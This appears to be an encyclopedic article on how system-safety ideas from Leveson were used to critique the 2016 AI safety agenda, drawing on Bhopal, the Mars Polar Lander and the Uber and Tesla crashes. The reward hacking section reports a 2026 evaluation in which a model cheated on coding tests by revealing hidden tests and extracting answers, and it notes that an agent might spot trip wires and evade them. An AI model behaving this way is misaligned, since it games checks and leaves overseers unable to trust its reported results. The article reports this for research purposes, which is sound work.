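# System-safety critiques of AI safety from the fairness and accountability community, 2019–2023

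## What system safety is, and who brought it to AI

System safety is the engineering discipline that identifies hazards in a whole system, including its people and organisations, and eliminates or controls them throughout the system's life. Aerospace engineers created it in the 1950s for US intercontinental ballistic missiles, according to *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, an MIT News interview with an MIT professor who is one of the field's leading figures.

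Between 2019 and 2023 a small group of researchers applied this discipline to artificial intelligence (AI) and used it to criticise the field called AI safety. Much of that field's research looks for the problem in an AI agent's objective, learning or behaviour. The critics were responding mainly to the research programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors. They argued that harm comes from a sociotechnical system, meaning technical parts, people and institutions whose behaviour depends on how they interact, and that repairing the model alone cannot make such a system safe. Their argument relies on a few precisely defined terms, most of them Leveson's.

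### Leveson's vocabulary

In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson defines an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss. Losses include death, injury, pollution, a failed mission, a damaged reputation and a late product launch. Amodei and his co-authors use "accident" more narrowly, for harmful and unexpected results from a system whose designer had another objective in mind. Leveson's *Safety-III* defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable.

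*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) follows Leveson's main book in defining a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident under worst-case surrounding conditions. This definition separates what designers can control from what they cannot. It also limits the analysis to states the system should never enter, leaving designers free to choose how to exclude them.

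A case in that book, *Engineering a Safer World*, illustrates the terms. In December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, and the wind carried it into the surrounding districts. By conservative estimates, 2,000 people died. The hazard, in Leveson's sense, is the escape, because the plant's engineers could control whether the chemical left its tank but not the wind.

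To stay out of a hazard, a system needs safety constraints, which are limits on how its parts behave or interact. One constraint at Bhopal was to keep the chemical no warmer than 5 °C, because above that it could react uncontrollably. The operating manual therefore required a refrigeration unit to run whenever the chemical was in the system, and an alarm was to sound at 11 °C. To save money, the plant's managers turned the refrigeration off. They then stored the chemical at nearly 20 °C, raised the alarm threshold to match, and stopped logging the tank temperatures.

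A constraint holds only as long as somebody enforces it. Leveson uses the term "safety control structure" for the people, organisations and rules that set and enforce constraints. Dobbe counts physical design, company procedure, government regulation and workplace culture as forms of control. At Bhopal, most of these controls had decayed. The company had halved the maintenance and operating staff and abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the pipe-washing that let water into the tank. Union Carbide's own auditors had reported leaking valves two years before the disaster, but nobody made sure they were repaired.

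Both the company and the Indian government blamed the worker who washed the pipes. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson treats him as a minor figure and argues that, given the plant's condition, something else would have set off the disaster if he had not. Nobody can prove this, but a similar leak the year before, with milder consequences, supports it.

Safety is thus an emergent property, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts. The essay *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Leveson: "Safety is a system property, not a component property." She usually explains this by distinguishing safety from reliability, which is a part's capacity to do what its makers specified. Her example in *Safety-III* is a reliable gun. Firing it in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, is safe, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is not, even though the gun is just as reliable there.

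Backup components do not close this gap. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main guidance computer and its backup received the same unexpected input value and both shut down, as they were designed to, Leveson recounts in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. The rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The engineers had planned for random hardware faults, which a second computer helps protect against, but not for a design error that both computers shared. The software came from the Ariane 4, and the function that triggered the shutdown served no purpose on the new rocket after take-off.

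Leveson represents one of several schools of thought on safety. In *Safety-III* she argues against Erik Hollnagel, who wants safety work to study how things go right, and against the theory of "high reliability organisations", which she says conflates reliability with safety. She also distinguishes her approach from standard system safety engineering, which still explains hazards by linear chains of failures. The critics therefore brought to AI a newer branch of the discipline, founded on systems theory. By Leveson's account, its roots go back some 70 years, but it is only now becoming the prevailing approach for the most complex systems.

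System safety has a good record in some fields. Leveson credits engineering of the whole system with a very large fall in aviation accidents. This evidence is one industry's history over decades, with no comparison group, and it supports the general approach better than it supports any particular definition. The record in healthcare is less clear. Dobbe lists it with aviation as a field that has made the lessons of system safety central, whereas Leveson finds that it uses few formal procedures of this kind and has made limited progress.

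### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

NASA permanently lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander when the spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999. This is the clearest of the five cases in Leveson's paper on spacecraft, because the most probable cause of the loss was an interaction between components that each worked roughly as specified.

Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that generated a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The flight software had to shut down the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of that signal, because an engine still firing could overturn the lander. Leveson explains that the sensors were also known to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, long before landing.

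The lander's legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt triggered its touchdown sensors. The software sampled each sensor a hundred times a second, treated two positive readings in a row as contact with the ground, and stored that result. At 40 metres it checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position. The jolt had long passed, so the sensors passed the check, but the stored result remained. The software then used that result to cut the engines, and the lander fell the rest of the way, hitting the surface at about 22 metres per second.

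This account is a reconstruction because the lander transmitted nothing during its descent. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a board to investigate. The board had little doubt about this failure but could not rule out others, according to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister craft under Mars-like temperatures, and both times at least one false signal lasted long enough to have stopped the engines.

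Whether the software "met its requirements" depends on which document one reads. The requirements for the lander as a whole prohibited any use of the touchdown data until the craft was close to the ground. That sentence was left out of the software specification, and neither document described the false signal. The programmers built what was specified, and nobody tested how the software would handle a false signal. Yet the software also had a general requirement, as Leveson notes, to guard against a premature touchdown signal, and it did not meet that requirement.

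One extra line of code, which the team for the next lander added, would have cleared the stored result. Although this could be called an ordinary bug, the people who could have asked for that line may never have had all the information they needed. The mechanical engineers had seen the false signal in their leg tests, but the programmers, it seems, had not heard of it. The decision to start reading the sensors so early was also reasonable in itself, because it kept the processor's load steady, and sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions.

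Conditions higher in the organization made such a gap more likely. According to JPL, the project had to deliver a lander for about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder. The laboratory kept its own team small, relied on the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, and had essentially no line managers involved. After a sister mission, the Mars Climate Orbiter, failed in September 1999, more than 50 senior experts reviewed what could go wrong in the landing. They listed a premature touchdown signal as a possibility, but the contractor's description of the software and its tests satisfied them that there was no cause for concern.

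In Leveson's terms, the accident is the loss of the mission, although nobody was hurt. The hazard is a lander with its engines off while still well above the ground, because Martian gravity will then make it crash. The missing safety constraint is that the engines must not stop before a leg touches the surface. The safety control structure consists of the requirements, reviews, tests and managers that should have enforced that constraint. A more reliable sensor of the same design would not have prevented the accident.

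Her other cases fit this pattern less well. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after someone used English units in a file that called for metric ones, and a military satellite ended up in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant. Both were mistakes in single components, but Leveson also explains why they went uncaught. On the day of the satellite's launch, for example, the rocket's software was reporting a roll rate of zero when it should have registered the Earth's rotation, and nobody was responsible for monitoring that figure. She allows for such exceptions by writing that the components worked to specification "in most cases".

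### From fairness research to system safety

Most of the people who brought system safety to AI came from research on fairness and accountability. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT, known as FAT* until 2020) brings together computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists who study the harm that automated decisions do in courts, welfare offices, hiring and policing. Much of its early technical work proposed mathematical definitions of fairness that a developer could impose on a model's outputs.

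In 2019 Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi attacked that habit in "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems". (Vertesi, a sociologist, had earlier studied the teams that run NASA's Mars rovers.) Computer scientists work by abstraction: they draw a boundary around a problem, define its inputs and outputs, and ignore what lies outside. The paper describes five traps that await anyone who treats fairness in this way:

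- **Framing:** modelling the algorithm and leaving out the rest of the system in which fairness has to hold, such as the judge who reads a risk score.
- **Portability:** moving a tool built for one social setting into another where it misleads or does harm.
- **Formalism:** expecting a formula to capture a concept such as fairness, which depends on procedure and context and which people contest.
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it.
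- **Solutionism:** failing to consider that the best answer may involve no technology at all.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" draws on science and technology studies, the social-scientific study of how technology gets made and used. It offers no procedure for analysing hazards, but its traps closely resemble errors in the accidents Leveson studied. The framing trap is a mistake about where the system ends. The portability trap has an exact counterpart in the Ariane 5, which flew with software written for another rocket. The fairness and accountability community already suspected that system boundaries were being drawn too narrowly, and system safety offered it a tested method for drawing wider ones.

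Roel Dobbe did the most to connect the two literatures. He worked at the AI Now Institute, a New York institute that studies the social consequences of AI, and then at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. He and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for her audits of commercial facial-analysis systems, re-examined the 2016 agenda in light of real accidents. Dobbe also worked with Thomas Krendl Gilbert of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yonatan Mintz, who teaches industrial engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They argued that design decisions about safety are often value choices that no measurement can settle. In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe worked through seven lessons from Leveson's book.

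The theory had to be extended to apply to welfare offices as well as rockets. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) quote Leveson and her colleague Joel Moses on emergent properties, which engineers control by placing constraints on components and their interactions. The quoted passage is about safety, but Dobbe and his colleagues apply it to values in general, including fairness. Everyone at NASA agreed that a lander crash was a loss, but people who disagree about policing or welfare fraud may not agree on what the losses are. This is a difficulty because Leveson's definition of safety requires a list of losses before the engineering can start.

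The two camps had ties to each other. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a leading centre for research on aligning AI with human values, partly funded Gilbert, and the 2021 paper lists it as his affiliation. The same paper disputes the programme of the centre's founder, Stuart Russell, for "provably beneficial" machines that learn what people prefer. Its acknowledgements thank David Krueger and Michael Dennis, who both work on alignment, and Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind philosopher who has written on it, as well as Joan Greenbaum, a pioneer of participatory design. Dobbe and colleagues call technical work necessary but not sufficient, and they cite with approval methods that let a learning system hand over to a safety controller before a disaster.

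Several of the main texts circulated long before their formal publication, so their dates are easy to confuse. The re-reading of the 2016 agenda has the most misleading date. Its public preprint is from the end of 2023, but Dobbe and his co-authors were already citing it in 2021 as a work of 2020. All of the main arguments therefore took shape before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, although Dobbe's chapter briefly discusses large language models and judges them "unsafe by design".

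| Text | First appearance | Formal publication |
|---|---|---|
| Selbst and co-authors, "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" | by January 2019 | FAT* conference, January 2019 |
| Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, first, short version of the hard choices argument | preprint, November 2019 | AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, 2020 |
| Raji and Dobbe, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" | workshop paper, 2020 | no journal version; public preprint, December 2023 |
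| Dobbe and colleagues, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* | manuscript, June 2021 | the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, 2021 |
| Dobbe, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* | manuscript, January 2022 | written for the *Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*, then forthcoming |

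## The 2016 accident agenda in its own terms

The programme that the critics attacked measures a system's results against what its designer intended. Besides its broad definition of an accident, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a narrower one that limits the causes to machine learning: a wrong objective, carelessness about the learning process, or another implementation error. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander fits only the broad definition, because the lander's software did not use machine learning. Intentional harm fits neither definition, and the paper puts it under a separate heading, "abuse".

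Amodei and his co-authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, sort accidents by where in the design process things go wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, which leads to negative side effects and reward hacking. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check the system against it often (scalable oversight). Or the objective may be right, but the system learns badly because it has too little data or poorly chosen data. That can make its experiments dangerous (safe exploration) or make it fail when conditions differ from those in training (distributional shift). They illustrate all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

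### Side effects and the vase

Suppose the robot has to carry a box across a room and a vase of water stands in the way. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, and the straight path is quicker, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who foresees this can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but offices also contain sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can list everything. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the surroundings, which they call an impact regularizer. In its simplest form, the robot maximises

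score = task reward − w × change,

where w is the weight that the designer gives to the penalty.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned several such problems into small computer games in which reaching the goal adds 50 points and each step subtracts one. In a hypothetical game with those values, a straight path takes 10 steps, a path around the vase takes 14, and the robot can also stand still and score zero. Moving the box and breaking the vase each count as one unit of change.

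| Weight w | Straight through the vase | Around the vase | Standing still | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 0 | breaks the vase |
| 2 | 36 | 34 | 0 | breaks the vase |
| 10 | 20 | 26 | 0 | goes around |
| 40 | −40 | −4 | 0 | nothing |

The robot avoids breaking the vase when w is between 4 and 36. Below 4, the four extra steps outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase. Above 36, the penalty for moving the box, which is itself a change, is so large that doing the job no longer yields a net reward.

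That range depends on how the designer measures change. If the measure is distance moved, carrying the box across the room might count as 10 units and tipping the vase as one. The straight path then scores 40 − 11w and the detour 36 − 10w. The detour scores higher only when w exceeds 4, and by then both paths score below zero. So the robot doesn't take the detour at any weight. It breaks the vase at weights up to about 3.6 and stands still at higher ones. Amodei and colleagues warned that such penalties may be very sensitive to the measure. They gave the example of a spinning fan, which counts as constant under one description of the room and as constantly changing under another.

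The designer also has to choose a baseline for measuring change. If the baseline is the room's starting state, the robot will resist everyone else's changes as well as avoid making its own. Using the state the room would have been in had the robot done nothing removes that fault, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot already holding a heavy box. Leike and colleagues add that this baseline can reward a robot for finishing its task and then undoing the result.

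One of the games in Leike and colleagues' study tests for side effects. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the visible reward does not depend on where the box ends up. A hidden score subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where it can't be pushed back out. The two learning algorithms in the study became good at collecting the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden scores of games like this one. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for avoiding side effects. The result shows that the problem arises even in a very simple setting, but it does not show whether any remedy works.

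Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, so that the robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no use for the water there. They discussed a measure called empowerment, which tracks how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, so the idea would not work as it stands. They called all these proposals preliminary and wrote that none would replace extensive testing or a designer's study of how a particular product could fail.

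### Reward hacking, in theory and in 2026

In reward hacking, an agent satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. If the designer rewards bleach consumption because good cleaning uses a lot of bleach, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Real cases already existed in 2016. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer.

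Amodei and colleagues argue that these cases of reward hacking have general causes beyond the carelessness of individual designers. An agent sees only part of the world, so its reward usually depends on imperfect perception. More complex systems have more bugs to exploit. Some physical device also has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough access could tamper with it. For these reasons, they expect reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grow more complex.

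Evidence from 2026 supports them. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. On some, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden methods. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

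The result depended on how METR scored these attempts. When METR counted them as failures, its usual practice, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software setup. In its documentation, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and of fabricated research results, as R&D World reported.

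METR says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It observed the cheating in a test after training had ended, so its figures cannot show whether similar tricks earned the model reward during training. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR was partly reassured that the cheating was so open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Amodei and colleagues had raised the same difficulty ten years earlier, when they suggested planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that reveal an agent's attempts to cheat. They noted that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and do damage elsewhere.

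### Costly oversight and risky learning

The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. The reliable way to check its judgement is to ask people whether they have lost anything, but nobody will answer that question every time the robot empties a wastebasket. The robot has to learn mostly from signals that are easier to get, such as whether the floor looks clean. Amodei and colleagues propose studying this as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which actions earn reward) in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time. Their suggested first experiment shows the reward in a random 10% of trials and tests whether the agent learns nearly as well as when it sees the reward in every trial. They hope that rare but reliable checks would discourage the robot from hiding a mess under the rug, because hiding messes would make the floor's appearance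 useless as a guide to the real reward.

Trial and error also means trying things whose results the agent cannot foresee. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers often add a fixed rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the dangers are few and the engineers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Alternatives include practising in simulation, staying within conditions from which the agent can recover, and asking a person before a risky step, though asking brings back the burden of oversight.

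Distributional shift can cause the robot to use harsh factory chemicals in an office, or to wash the first office pet it meets with soap. A system in new conditions may perform badly and still be confident. One statistical remedy gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. If noisy recordings make up 10% of a speech system's training data but 50% of what it will hear in use, each noisy example gets five times its original weight. The method assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same in both settings. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable, and worry that a system relying on it could fail without anyone noticing.

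### Why the agenda kept to technical problems

Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today". Much of the public debate at the time was about superintelligent machines, and they thought such scenarios encouraged imprecise speculation. They also wanted solutions that would work across different systems. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, so a penalty learned for one might also work for the other. They expected the problems to matter more as systems became more autonomous, because people cannot always correct a machine that directly controls an industrial process.

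"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contrasts systems that directly control the world with systems that only make a recommendation to a person, such as speech systems, which it says typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". This is the weakest part of the paper's case for its scope. A risk score that a judge reads is also only a recommendation, and the fairness researchers studied harm of that kind.

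"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" states strong support for research on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy. Its survey of related efforts lists one question each for privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy; the fairness question is how to make sure that machine-learning systems do not discriminate. Amodei and colleagues say that these topics overlap with accidents and have "both urgency and great promise". They also praise engineers who formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but their survey has no entry for system safety. The paper's narrow scope is therefore an openly stated division of labour that leaves the organisation around the model to other people.

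Some readers combined the agenda with theories of organisational accidents. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) calls the 2016 paper a "landmark" and repeats its five problems, but takes much of its framework from normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems.

### Doubts from inside the field

Among their remedies for side effects, Amodei and colleagues mention leaving the robot uncertain about its reward. Stuart Russell built his programme for "provably beneficial" machines on this idea. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates the three principles of his 2019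 book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

A robot that is uncertain about its objective can do better by letting its owner switch it off. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to an action being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot first lets the owner, who knows the true value, switch it off in the bad case, the average rises to 6. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting. The argument weakens if the owner often judges wrongly, and it covers only a single owner. Russell lists as an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people.

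Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, question whether better objectives could ever be enough. They compare a reward function to a contract. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that no contract can cover every contingency. On this view, wrong rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a learning system with points in a boat-racing game, and the system collected them by circling around the targets and never finished the race.

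They then return to the vase and replace the robot with a hired worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes. She still walks around the vase, because courts, employers and custom fill the gaps in her contract, and she can predict that they would hold the damage against her. A penalty on change cannot fill those gaps. If a deadline ruled out the detour, a person would want to know whether the boxes held old files or equipment for trauma patients. The robot in the first calculation above would break the vase at any weight below 20 and stand still at any weight above it, whatever the boxes held.

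Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that nobody can solve alignment "without support from external normative structure", meaning the laws, customs and institutions from which people learn what a community will punish. They add that any overall measure of social welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, so a system will always be misaligned with somebody. Yet they propose building machines that can read and predict a community's norms, and put off the question of whether robots will also need new legal institutions. A system-safety approach would start with those institutions, because constraints need somebody to enforce them.

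Irving and Askell (2019) acknowledged in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that most safety researchers focused on machine learning and that this background was not sufficient for the experiments the field needed. They were working on "debate", a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the more truthful and useful one. Debate works only if people are good enough judges, which machine learning cannot establish, so they proposed experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge. In one informal trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, a lay judge believed the lying debater because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest debater had not noticed. When Irving and Askell announced the paper, they also called for full-time social scientists to join OpenAI.

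The social science they draw on is mostly the psychology of individual judgement. They mainly discuss aligning a system with one person, because they consider that hard enough already, and say little about the companies and agencies that would use it. They also suggest that when people disagree, a system can usually fall back on inaction, which is "hopefully safe". Falling back on inaction works for many decisions that can wait, but not for a spacecraft during its descent.

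The plainest statement came later, when Russell wrote in *If We Succeed* (2022) that an AI system's success should be measured by the real-world consequences of using it rather than by the accuracy of its predictions. He said this requires "a theory of sociotechnical embedding", comparable to what city planning does for buildings. Without one, the market would be left to sort good uses from bad, which he thought unlikely to work. He credited other contributors to the volume with addressing these issues and turned to his own subject, the consequences of general-purpose AI.

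## Three of its problems tested against real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) examined three of the five problems (safe exploration, negative side effects and scalable oversight) using real events instead of the imaginary cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues had used. They looked for cases that fit the definition of each problem and asked what the definition failed to cover. They concluded that the agenda's vocabulary describes part of what goes wrong when people use AI systems, but that a full account must also include the people and organisations around the software.

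The text is a few pages long and dates from 2020, though it was released publicly later. Most of its evidence comes from press reports and earlier research, but for two car crashes it relies on official investigations, so anyone can compare its argument with their findings.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Uber was testing self-driving software on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, when one of its cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee, the "vehicle operator", sat in the driver's seat so that she could take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that establishes the causes of transport accidents without assigning blame, investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated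 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's data.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. To predict where an object would go, the software classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and in most cases combined a typical goal for that class with the object's earlier positions. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Herzberg kept walking towards the car's lane, but each time the software changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions and started again.

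| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
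| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency mainly as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g. Uber worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in such cases, without alerting the operator. After that second, if braking as hard as the software allowed could still prevent the collision, the car would do so. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

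The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting.

Raji and Dobbe treat the crash as a case of safe exploration, because Uber was putting other road users at risk to collect data for its software. They argue that everyone expected a system under development to fail sometimes, so safety depended on the measures around it. One such measure was the cameras that filmed Uber's operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. They say this neglect led the NTSB to declare Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause.

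The NTSB instead found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board called all three a consequence of the company's safety culture. It also named two other contributing factors, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The press release in Raji and Dobbe's reference list has the word "contributed" in its title. Dobbe's 2022 chapter correctly gives the operator's role as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors.

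The mistake is about the official label more than the weight of the evidence. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported that when the board met to determine the cause, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", meaning the safety culture. The NTSB report supports him. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 staff but no safety division and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of testing on public roads. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its video checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year, yet investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings.

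A more serious problem is Raji and Dobbe's inference that the primary cause of the crash was people's lack of engagement with the safety feature "rather than the technical function of the safety feature itself". The NTSB found the technical safeguards deficient too. The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

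Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also staged the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Technical repairs would therefore probably have prevented the death even with a distracted operator.

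The failure to make the repairs earlier still needs an organisational explanation. Uber's operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks and trained with dummies that imitated them. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, yet its software could not assume that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. As with the Mars Polar Lander, some people on the project knew about a condition that the software's design did not properly cover. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would control the brakes, so the conflict that had disabled the emergency braking was solvable.

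### The death in Williston

The second crash happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone on Autopilot, Tesla's name for systems that control speed and keep the car in its lane while the driver remains responsible. An oncoming truck turned left across its path, and the car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

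Raji and Dobbe emphasise that the driver could have braked at any moment. They compare this override to "safe interruptibility", a term AI safety researchers use for people's ability to stop a system. The override did not help because the driver had come to rely on Autopilot. Tesla checked his attention by monitoring how he handled the steering wheel, a method the NTSB judged ineffective.

The comparison is loose. Research on safe interruptibility deals with a learning agent that might come to resist interruption because interruption reduces its reward, and nothing of the kind happened in the Tesla. The "absent supervisor" that Raji and Dobbe see in the Tempe crash is also a loose match. In the games of Leike and colleagues, the phrase refers to an agent that behaves worse when nobody is watching, but Uber's software behaved as its engineers had designed it to, whether or not the operator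 was watching the road. In both cases, Raji and Dobbe use a term for a flaw in the agent to describe a failure of the person who should have been watching it.

Raji and Dobbe's account of the cause is also incomplete. They never mention the truck driver's failure to give way, which the NTSB listed first in its finding. The NTSB combined this with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It said Autopilot's design had contributed to that overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. Raji and Dobbe also describe the driver as "bewildered and terrified" and too unprepared to act, although the NTSB attributed his lack of reaction to inattention.

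Their point about human backup still deserves to be taken seriously. The NTSB reviewed research on automation for its Tempe report and noted that people are worse at noticing failures in a system that seldom fails. A company that improves its software can therefore weaken its last safeguard, the human backup, and no study of the software alone would reveal this. The danger also persisted after the first investigation. In March 2019, another Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a collision with a semitrailer, as the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* records.

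A technical limit mattered here too. The car's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and could not do so, according to the board's press release, which appears in the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*. In the same release, Sumwalt said that Tesla should have had safeguards to stop drivers from using the system on certain roads. Such a safeguard is software that a company has to decide to install, so the case does not divide neatly into technical and human causes.

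### Who was exploring?

In the 2016 agenda, the learning agent itself explores, which neither car did. Uber's software followed a fixed design, and engineers later used the recordings to improve it. The Tesla was a finished product that a customer was using, although Raji and Dobbe call it "effectively in public beta-testing" because Tesla used data from its customers' cars to train new models.

They have therefore applied the idea of exploration to the company instead of the agent. This has some merit because a pedestrian runs the same kind of risk whether an algorithm or a test programme is experimenting near her. Some of the agenda's remedies also work for companies, such as exploring only where recovery is possible. After the Tempe crash, Uber confined its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in the car, which applies the same principle to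 a fleet.

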